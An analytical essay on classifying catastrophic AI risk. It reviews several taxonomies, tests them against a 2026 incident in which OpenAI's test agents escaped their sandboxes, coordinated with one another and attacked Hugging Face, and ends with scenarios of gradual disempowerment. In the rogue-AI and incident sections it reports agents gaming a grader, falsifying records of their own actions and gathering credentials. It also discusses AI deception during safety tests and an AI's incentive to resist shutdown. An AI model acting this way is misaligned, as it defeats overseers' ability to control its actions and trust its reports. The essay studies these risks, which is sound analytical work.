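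Three years later, some of this was law in California, but in June 2026 Anthropic was still proposing that governments require frontier developers to use outside evaluators. Even careful organisations make mistakes. The AI Security Institute's setup error in the Zero Energy test hurt nobody, but the people who made it were AI safety specialists who knew the models they were handling were dangerous.

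### Rogue AI

A rogue AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend, and people cannot reliably control it. The other three sources have equivalents in older technologies, but an oil spill doesn't resist the people cleaning it up. Hendrycks and colleagues describe four problems that could lead to such a system or make it more dangerous:

- *Proxy gaming*: people give an AI a measurable stand-in for what they want, and it achieves the stand-in without achieving the real aim.
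- *Goal drift*: an AI's goals change as it adapts to its surroundings, in ways that nobody chose.
- *Power-seeking*: an AI tries to gain money, computing power or influence, because these help with almost any goal.
- *Deception*: an AI misleads people about what it is doing or intends to do, for example by behaving well only while someone is checking.

Proxy gaming had the best evidence in 2023. OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game in which players also score points by hitting targets. The AI found a place where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it outscored human-style play without finishing the race, often crashing into other boats. Similarly, American healthcare software that looked for patients who needed extra care used their past medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same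 needs, so the software picked out fewer than half of the Black patients it should have.

Neither system was dangerous to humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that more intelligent AI will find more loopholes, and that AI with more power to act will do more damage by exploiting them. At the extreme, a very capable system would pursue a flawed target with no regard for human life.

They call goal drift the most speculative part of their account. People often start by wanting money for what it buys and end up wanting it for its own sake. An AI that learns from rewards might likewise come to want something it first sought as a means, such as computing power, if having it repeatedly coincided with success. This could happen only if the AI kept learning after its release, or if its successors inherited and altered its goals.

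Power-seeking doesn't require such a change. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that even a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. The 2023 evidence came from a game of hide-and-seek, in which AI players learned to build shelters out of movable objects without being rewarded for using tools. That shows an AI discovering a useful intermediate step, which is very different from seeking power over people.

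Hendrycks and colleagues set out the argument for worrying about power-seeking in three premises:

1. People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. It is probably harder to build agents that humans control perfectly than agents that they control imperfectly, and the imperfect ones will still be tempting to use.
3. Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

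The argument's conclusion is that AI could disempower humanity. The first premise seems true, since companies already sell AI agents. The argument depends mostly on the third. Even if that premise is true, the argument needs another step, because an agent that seeks power might fail to get it. Companies could catch early, clumsy attempts and learn from them.

Deception would remove that opportunity. Volkswagen programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during laboratory tests, and a capable AI might likewise pass its safety tests by recognising them. In one 2023 example, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding it. The robot did not intend to deceive anyone, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until people depend on it too much to switch it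 off, and then pursues its own goals.

They would keep AI out of critical infrastructure and forbid it to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, until researchers have shown that it is safe. They also suggest an off-switch that the United States, China, Britain and other countries would operate jointly, and legal liability for cloud companies that host rogue systems. Their remaining proposals are for research on making AI honest, understanding its inner workings, removing hidden abilities, and strengthening the AI systems that supervise other AI.

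By 2026, evidence of deception came from tests of language models as well as from games and robot hands. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports on Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In some tests, when researchers told the model to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective", it seemed more willing to manipulate or deceive other participants than earlier models from Anthropic and other developers. Anthropic considered the overall risk low but not negligible.

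The instruction to be single-minded encourages ruthless behaviour, so this doesn't show that the model has secret goals. But many customers would give an agent a similar instruction, such as to get the lowest price or close the most sales. The finding is therefore closer to proxy gaming than to a treacherous turn. The more capable model was the less scrupulous one, which is consistent with what Hendrycks and colleagues predicted.

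### How a race can end in an attack

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how the four sources can interact. In their first example, competition leads a company to spend less on information security. One of its models leaks, and someone with malicious intent uses it. The race has increased organisational risk, which has made malicious use more likely.

In another example, a hurried company with a poor safety culture mistakes progress in AI capabilities for progress in safety. Its models improve faster, which puts more pressure on competitors and leaves less time to learn how to control such models. Eventually someone releases a powerful system and loses control of it.

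So a single disaster can belong under three headings at once. The headings are still useful, just as smoking and asbestos are distinct causes of lung cancer even though some patients have been exposed to both. But because the headings overlap, nobody can find the total risk by adding up the risks from the four sources. If the chain from race to leak to attack has a 3% chance of happening, a forecaster who counts it once under each of the three headings will get 9%. Yampolskiy had similarly admitted that most of the problems he listed could go in several categories.

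The chain also conflicts with the paper's conclusion, where Hendrycks and colleagues call all four sources "proximate causes". A proximate cause is the one closest to the harm. In the leak example that is the attacker, and the race is the most distant cause. Competition is also a distant cause in much of their evidence about it. They present the Bhopal gas leak as a result of competitive pressure, but its immediate causes were bad maintenance and poor training, which are organisational failures. Even their flash war begins with a malfunction. It would be more accurate to treat the race mainly as a condition that makes accidents, misuse and loss of control more likely.

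Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model leaks, and a 10% chance that somebody then uses it to cause a catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%, and halving either chance halves it. A government can therefore reduce the risk at one step, for example by improving security, even if it can't stop the AI race. But a treaty that slowed the race could reduce several risks at once, which may be why Hendrycks and colleagues give it so much importance.

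Events in 2026 suggest that the leak may not be necessary. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's description of one attempt to copy a model's abilities as "an industrial-scale, covert campaign". Such a campaign uses the model's answers, so nobody has to steal its files. People who want to misuse AI can also download openly available models. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic has seen banned users switch to open-source models, and the government of Mali ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other companies' AI. Better security at the leading companies would still keep their most dangerous models out of the wrong hands, but only while the models that anyone can download remain less capable.

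### Where harm to society fits

The taxonomy has no heading for harm to society, although mass unemployment, growing dependence on machines and the loss of a shared sense of truth could all be catastrophic. Propaganda and concentrated power come under malicious use, and the biased healthcare software is an example in the discussion of rogue AI. Most of the rest falls under AI races, on the grounds that competition drives automation. Hendrycks and colleagues take these harms seriously and argue that some could grow into catastrophes.

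Job losses from automation fit awkwardly under AI races. A tax office has no competitors, but it may still replace its clerks with AI because the AI is cheaper. If every country did the same, unemployment could become severe without any race. Safety rules, treaties and human approval of nuclear launches would not help the clerks. Public control of AI is the only proposed remedy that might, if governments used it to share the profits. The job losses do not fit the other three categories either, because the tax office meant no harm and made no mistake, and its AI worked as intended.

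## Other classifications, tried on one real event

Several other classifications of AI risk do cover the clerks who lose their jobs to a tax office's software. They differ because their authors wanted to know different things, such as whether anyone meant harm, who should answer for it, or what a company ought to test for. They are easier to compare when applied to the same event. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, independent researchers and the State of California have all described the break-in at length, and they disagree about what kind of event it was.

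### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began a round of tests to measure how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a "sandbox", a virtual computer that should have had no contact with the internet or the other agents. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how some agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Within a week about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

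The agents were trying to get a good score. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the automatic grader to check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI also found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

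Some agents refused to take part. One described the activity as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and wrote that it should not join. But of the 533 agents that used the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

OpenAI had missed an early warning. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much this mattered. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California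 Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

### What went wrong, and whether anyone meant it

Many people who work on AI divide its risks into misuse, in which people use AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious, and accidents, in which an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how AI changes people's circumstances and incentives, and how those incentives affect what people do with AI. They gave the example of the European railways before the First World War. The timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not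 at all, which some historians think helped cause the war, although nobody misused the trains and they ran as planned.

If a less malicious user or a more careful engineer would have made the harm much less likely, it was misuse or an accident. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause was structural. The tax office is a structural case, because a more sympathetic manager would save the clerks' jobs only until the next round of budget cuts. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put job losses under structural risk, along with monopolies and the erosion of privacy.

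The same event can be both accidental and structural. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe intended this overlap, since they meant the structural perspective to complement the other two.

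The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident by their definitions, since nobody told the agents to attack the company. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and the software developer Simon Willison called the event an "accidental cyber-attack". The agents planned the attack in some detail, so it was an accident only on OpenAI's part. Whether the break-in was also structural depends on why OpenAI ran the tests as it did.

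The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three similar categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, so the break-in belongs there, although the word fits poorly because the hacking succeeded. The clerks' case belongs under systemic risks, which include disruption of the labour market and threats to human autonomy.

This division mixes causes of harm, such as malicious use and malfunctions, with harms, such as job losses. If a thousand hospitals came to depend on one AI model and it failed, the failure would be a malfunction and the dependence would be a systemic risk, so anyone adding up the categories could count the same deaths twice.

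### Who acted, and who should answer for it

In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell proposed a taxonomy based on accountability. They asked whose actions led to a harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. The result was six types of risk, which Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists in a survey of earlier classifications:

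- *Diffusion of responsibility*: many people build or use the AI, and no one in particular is accountable for the result.
- *"Bigger than expected"*: the makers expected the AI to have little effect on society, but it has a large and harmful one, as when something escapes from a laboratory.
- *"Worse than expected"*: the makers wanted the AI to have a large effect and thought it would be a good one, but it turns out to be harmful.
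- *Willful indifference*: the makers knowingly allow harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.
- *Criminal weaponization*: criminals create AI in order to do harm.
- *State weaponization*: governments use AI in war or law enforcement.

Critch and Russell have no category for rogue AI because they always look for the people responsible. They have no separate category for societal risk either, since all six of their types cover society-wide harm. The clerks' case would count as diffusion of responsibility, or as willful indifference if the software's makers foresaw mass unemployment and sold it anyway.

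Under Critch and Russell's classification, the break-in was "bigger than expected" if OpenAI honestly thought the sandboxes would hold, and willful indifference if it knew they might not, leaving aside the event's small scale. California's lawyers allege that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would be indifference, while missing them would be closer to an honest mistake. The classification is useful here because the choice between the two types depends on what OpenAI knew, which a court could determine by reading the company's internal messages.

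Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified global catastrophic risks from AI by the AI's level and by agency. The level can be narrow, young (at about human level) or mature (far beyond it). Chin lists their five kinds of agency as human agency, the AI's agency, the relationship between an AI and a human, many agents, and no agency. The two scales give 15 combinations.

The clerks probably fall under narrow AI and many agents, because thousands of employers make separate decisions. The break-in is harder to place. OpenAI's models are too versatile to be narrow, so "young AI" seems the best fit, but 700 cooperating agents could count either as the AI's agency or as many agents. The scale of AI levels also doesn't account for uneven abilities, which were also a problem for "long-term".

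### What to look for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a more practical purpose, which is to help companies decide what dangers to assess in their most capable models. It names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

"Systemic" has a different meaning in the EU code than in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In EU law it roughly means risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole European market or society. An engineered pandemic therefore counts as a systemic risk under the code, but as malicious use in the international report. Of the four risks named in the code, only manipulation is mainly societal, and job losses are not listed.

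The break-in counts as both loss of control and cyber offence. This overlap does little harm, because the code is a checklist and nobody needs to add its items together. A company that checked its models for both dangers would have two chances to notice the problem.

Chin wanted something more flexible than fixed categories, on the grounds that AI changes quickly, and described each risk along seven dimensions:

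- *Intent*: whether the harm is intentional or unintentional.
- *Competency*: whether the AI succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want.
- *Entity*: whether the risk comes from humans, AI or a combination.
- *Polarity*: whether a single agent causes the harm or several agents cause it by interacting.
- *Linearity*: whether one step leads simply to the next, or small failures combine and feed back on one another.
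- *Reach*: whether the harm stays mostly with those involved ("internalized") or spreads to third parties ("externalized").
- *Order*: whether the harm is a direct effect of AI or a consequence of some earlier effect, as when mass unemployment leads to political instability.

Chin applied these to six risks: CBRN, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. The last three each cover part of societal risk. The clerks' case falls under gradual loss of control, which Chin illustrates with a scenario where AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford to survive.

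The break-in also looks more like gradual than sudden loss of control. In the table below, the values for the break-in are a rough judgement, and the others come from Chin's summary.

| Dimension | The break-in | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Unintentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Competent | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | AI | AI | Variable |
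| Polarity | Multi-agent | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Non-linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Externalized | Internalized | Internalized |
| Order | First-order | First-order | First-order |

On the paper's seven dimensions, the break-in differs from gradual loss of control only in reach, but from sudden loss of control in polarity, linearity and reach. The closer match to gradual loss of control is misleading, because the attack lasted only about two and a half days and none of the dimensions measures speed. None measures severity either, which is surprising in a paper about catastrophes.

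Chin's other method, pathway modelling, works better on this case. It traces a risk from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. In Chin's biological example, the hazard is a software tool for designing biological agents, the event is the release of such an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

In the break-in, the hazard was a set of AI models that could hack and were running with reduced safeguards. Impossible tasks gave them a reason to cheat, and flaws in the sandboxes let them out. The event was the intrusion, and the consequence was the exposure of private data. Each step suggests a precaution, such as giving agents a way to report an impossible task or watching what they do on the network. But each of Chin's risk models covers only one scenario, and Chin doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

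### Rogue AI, a badly run test or a race

The break-in arguably fits three of the four sources of catastrophic risk that Hendrycks and colleagues list, as rogue AI, an organisational accident or a product of an AI race. The choice matters because each explanation suggests a different remedy.

The agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them, and for several days OpenAI did not have them under control, which is close to the definition of rogue AI. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained successful falsifications, all of them small. As far as anyone can tell from their written reasoning, the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, not people. Some agents also showed a modest form of power-seeking. According to OpenAI, they stopped working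 on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that would be useful to the group.

The agents did not need to be hostile to do any of this. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Of the problems Hendrycks and colleagues describe, proxy gaming is the closest match, because the agents pursued a score in a way that defeated the purpose of the test.

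If this explanation is right, the remedy is to train models differently. OpenAI is now rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible and teaching them to distrust instructions from other agents. During the attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation. Tighter security would not stop an agent from trusting a message like that. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

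There is also much evidence that OpenAI ran the tests badly. It left out safeguards that its public products have, and it was not running its software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In the same kind of test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments.

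California's case rests on this evidence. Its lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and call the attack "entirely foreseeable". Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

The remedies for a badly run test are tighter isolation, constant monitoring and clear authority to stop an experiment. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. California wants a court to order changes as well. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but disclosed only 27 to the public. The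 state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, along with any profits from the violations. If each incident counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the court-ordered changes and the loss of profits would probably matter more than the penalties.

Bonta also said that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", which suggests a race. OpenAI's reply suggests one too, perhaps unintentionally. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a spokesman's complaint that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If the labs do share this challenge, reforming one company would leave much of the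 risk in place, which is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural cause.

A remedy for a race between AI companies has to apply to all of them. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it described as significant cost, but it could not make its rivals do the same. On 12 November, four days before California sued, advocacy groups sued to stop five leading AI companies from developing their models further, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports. Such an order would at least treat the companies alike, but it could bind only those within reach of an American court.

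The evidence for a race is weaker than the rest. Investigators in the Uber case found out why the engineers had turned off the brake, but nobody has shown that fear of a competitor led OpenAI to leave its monitoring off. A company with no competitors would also have a reason to test its models without safeguards, because it needs to know what they can do. The whole industry could also share the problem simply because nobody has solved it yet.

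On present evidence, bad management explains the most, because the same kinds of model were far less likely to attack when OpenAI used controls it already had. But a company wouldn't need those controls if its models didn't cheat. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend) as of security.

### A catastrophic kind of cause, but not a catastrophe

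The break-in did little damage. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said its own customers' data was safe. Nobody was hurt. Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths. The break-in was far below that level, and well below California's much lower threshold.

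Its cause, however, is of a kind that people worry about because it could lead to a catastrophe. The EU lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and it accounts for two of Chin's six catastrophic risks. California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes an unsupervised cyberattack by a model as one of its kinds of conduct. An event can have such a cause without being a catastrophe. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dealt with in 1983 killed nobody, but historians still treat it as evidence about how a nuclear war might start.

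Including the break-in in a headline count of "catastrophic AI incidents" would mislead most readers, but leaving it out of a database because it had no victims would lose valuable evidence about how control fails. The simplest solution is to record cause and severity separately.

It is unclear how much the break-in reveals about larger disasters. The agents gained deep access to Hugging Face's servers, along with credentials for its internal messaging system, but took little because their goal required little. A malicious attacker with the same access could have done much more. But Hugging Face caught the intruders without knowing who they were, and a website for sharing models is less critical than a power grid. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which fairly describes how its controls failed, but it would be an exaggeration to say that millions of people narrowly escaped harm.

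### Are the categories subjective?

Chin found that the way authors choose and group catastrophic AI risks seems "fairly subjective". Some of the classifications Chin surveyed have three headings, some four and some six, and authors rarely explain why they chose that number.

Some of this variety is harmless. Critch and Russell wanted to know who is accountable, while the EU wanted companies to know what to test, so their lists were bound to differ. It is a more serious problem if people who use the same list to answer the same question classify the same event differently.

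Chin's own paper shows how easily this can happen. In the text, gradual loss of control has a "variable" competency and order, but in the summary table it is "competent" and "first-order". Chin also marks CBRN risk as internalized, meaning the harm falls mostly on those directly involved, but a pandemic started with a bioweapon would kill people worldwide who had nothing to do with it. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, but these are problems with applying them.

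Researchers could measure this kind of subjectivity by asking several people to sort the same incidents independently, then correcting for chance agreement. Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into three equally common categories. If they guessed, they would agree on about 33, so agreeing on 60 is about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement: (60 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33) = 0.40. Chin's paper is entirely qualitative and reports no such test.

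Whether OpenAI ignored the warning signs of the break-in or missed them is a question of fact. Whether the company or its models should get the blame is partly a moral question, and the parties have an interest in the answer. California needs a defendant, and it suits OpenAI to describe a problem that the whole industry shares. Only some of the dispute comes from vague categories. "Accident" causes the most confusion because some people take it to mean that nobody is at fault, yet most people blame Boeing for the two 737 MAX crashes, which were accidents.

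### What a good classification must do

A good classification of catastrophic risks should have a place for every case that matters, including that of the tax office's clerks. It should let people count each event once, so that they can estimate the total risk, and it should help them decide what to do. These aims conflict to some extent, because most disasters have several causes that someone could have removed, and a list of remedies needs to mention all of them.

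| Classification | Covers the cases | Counts each event once | Points to a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources | Mostly, but weak on harm to society | No | Yes |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Yes | No, by design | Yes, in broad terms |
| Critch and Russell | Yes | Yes, once the facts are known | Partly: it identifies who should answer |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Yes | Mostly | Hardly |
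| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | Not always | In broad terms |
| EU code's four risks | No | No | Yes, for developers |
| Chin's dimensions | Yes, apart from speed and severity | Yes, since each event has one profile | Partly |
| Chin's pathways | One scenario at a time | Yes, if the scenarios do not overlap | Yes, step by step |

Critch and Russell come closest to a scheme for counting, because the answers to their questions lead to a single type. But an engineer can't tell from "bigger than expected" what to repair. Chin's pathways are the best guide to repairs, but nobody could draw one for every possible disaster. Chin's dimensions are less helpful than they look, because for single-agent, internalized and first-order risks Chin only refers readers to the measures listed elsewhere. The other values come with their own suggested precautions, such as checking customers' identities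 for intentional harm.

Investigators can use one classification to count events and another to explain their causes. Air and road accident investigators count each crash once, then list as many causes as they find. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause of the Uber crash was a safety driver looking at a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. An investigator could likewise record the break-in at Hugging Face as one event with five exposed datasets and no casualties. The direct cause would be agents trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI's missing safeguards would be a contributing factor. The investigator would list pressure from competitors only if there were evidence of it.

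## Catastrophes that build up from ongoing harms

Many harms from AI have no clear beginning or end, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, which an investigator can record as one event. Software replaces a few more clerks each year, and each forged video makes people slightly less willing to believe what they see. Some researchers think such harms could add up to a catastrophe. If they are right, nobody can cleanly separate catastrophic risks from present harms, because some catastrophes would consist of present harms.

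### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe results from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent machine taking control of the world. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from many smaller harms, which weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change is similar in that no single tonne of carbon dioxide does noticeable damage, but together the emissions could cause irreversible changes.

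Most earlier writing on existential risk from AI focused on decisive catastrophes. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events" whose total effect is bad. Ord also described it as the point where humanity failed. An accumulative catastrophe would also have such a point, when recovery became impossible, though people might not recognise it until years later. Unlike in a decisive catastrophe, much of the damage would happen before that point.

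In a decisive catastrophe, one extremely capable system would reach into every part of society, whereas in an accumulative one, many ordinary systems would each damage a particular part, such as the banks or the press, and the damaged parts would then make one another worse. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends strict international control of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, and a network of regulators who share data about their own sectors to prevent an accumulative one.

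### A blackout in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. The letters stand for the harms that add up:

1. *Manipulation*: AI assistants feed people personalised propaganda and adjust it to their reactions, until rational public debate is nearly impossible.
2. *Insecurity*: criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and fake messages look exactly like real ones from friends or officials.
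3. *Surveillance and erosion of trust*: democracies monitor their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people start to censor themselves.
4. *Economic destabilisation*: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Trade has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one, and automated trading makes markets unstable.
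5. *Rights infringement*: breaches of privacy are routine, and AI profiling leads officials to treat some groups unfairly.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the tipping point is an AI-driven cyberattack that hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and the weakened financial markets crash. Riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh argues that irreversible collapse is then a real possibility.

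The scenario is meant to show how such a collapse could happen, and has no probabilities attached. It also doesn't show how much the earlier harms matter, since a blackout across three continents would be a disaster in any society. Nobody has good estimates of the chance that a healthy society would never recover from the attack, or of the same chance for the society of 2040. If the chances were 1% and 10%, the accumulated harms would account for nine-tenths of the danger. If they were 9% and 10%, the attack itself would account for nine-tenths.

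The claim that society could not recover is the weakest part of the argument. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse would reach everyone, but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 reached almost every country and societies still recovered, partly because interconnected countries could share vaccines. The argument better supports an accumulative global catastrophe than an existential one. Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker version, calling it "accumulative AI catastrophic risk".

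Another objection is that so many interacting harms are impossible to track. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity reflects reality, and proposes computer simulations and monitoring for early warning signs. This is sensible, but Kasirzadeh leaves others to work out where the critical thresholds are. Until somebody does, almost any bad news about AI could count as evidence that a collapse is approaching.

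### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe in which nothing has to break down. Their argument has six premises, which in plain terms are:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
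3. If AI takes over that work, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that gets rich by replacing its workers, for example, can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
6. If people lose enough influence in all of these systems, they will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

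The conclusion is that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

Consumers account for about 70% of American spending, and most of them get their money from wages. If AI did their jobs, companies would have less reason to make what people want. Political scientists have found that governments funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxes, tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded by AI profits might behave the same way. It would also need fewer human police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

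The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideologies have always had a limit, because a community that adopts one destructive enough will decline, and the ideology will decline with it. AI could remove this limit by continuing to spread an ideology however badly its human followers fared.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in how the world develops. In the absolute kind, AI outbids them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues think this could create a new problem, because citizens would rely on the state for their income while the state no longer needed them.

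The second premise has the best support, though oil states are only a rough guide. Norway has plenty of oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. This suggests that established institutions can survive a new source of income. Norway is weaker evidence about a world in which almost nobody's work is worth paying for, which no country has experienced.

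Institutions fail in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but in gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, they may work better than ever without serving people. A hospital that AI had made chaotic would be evidence for Kasirzadeh's scenario, while a hospital that ran perfectly without any human staff would fit gradual disempowerment. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the two as separate risks that rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the other.

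### Would anybody stop it?

People who are losing their jobs and influence usually object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse and for showing a society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". Technology may make a change possible, but people decide whether to adopt it. The advocacy groups that sued five AI companies in November 2026 are an early example of such opposition.

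The criticism is fair but a little overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to win over politicians and the public. Kasirzadeh also allows for partial recoveries. Jedlička, for his part, doesn't think opposition would make the future safe. A false rumour can ruin a sound bank by making its customers withdraw their money, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause serious conflict before the AI arrives. Resistance may therefore make a slow decline less likely and a sudden upheaval more likely.

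Tom Davidson raises an objection that is harder to answer in the post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their wages and influence, but asks how *everyone* could. Somebody will own the AI systems, and if the systems earn nothing, all the income goes to their human owners. If the systems earn wages, competition between easily copied AI workers may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left.

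The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would also have AI advisers. If those advisers were honest, they would warn these people well before they lost control, and a group that small could probably agree on what to do. On this view, a few people would probably end up with nearly all the power, unless the AI were misaligned. Davidson guesses that a world in which aligned AI leaves every human powerless is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

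Several answers to Davidson are possible, but none is decisive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is not always zero-sum, so a government and its citizens can lose it at the same time. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that property rights protect people only while AI gains more from trading with them than from breaking the rules, and that AI gains nothing from the trade once it no longer needs people. But an AI that breaks the rules whenever it benefits from doing so is already misaligned, so this argument supports Davidson's view of where the danger lies.

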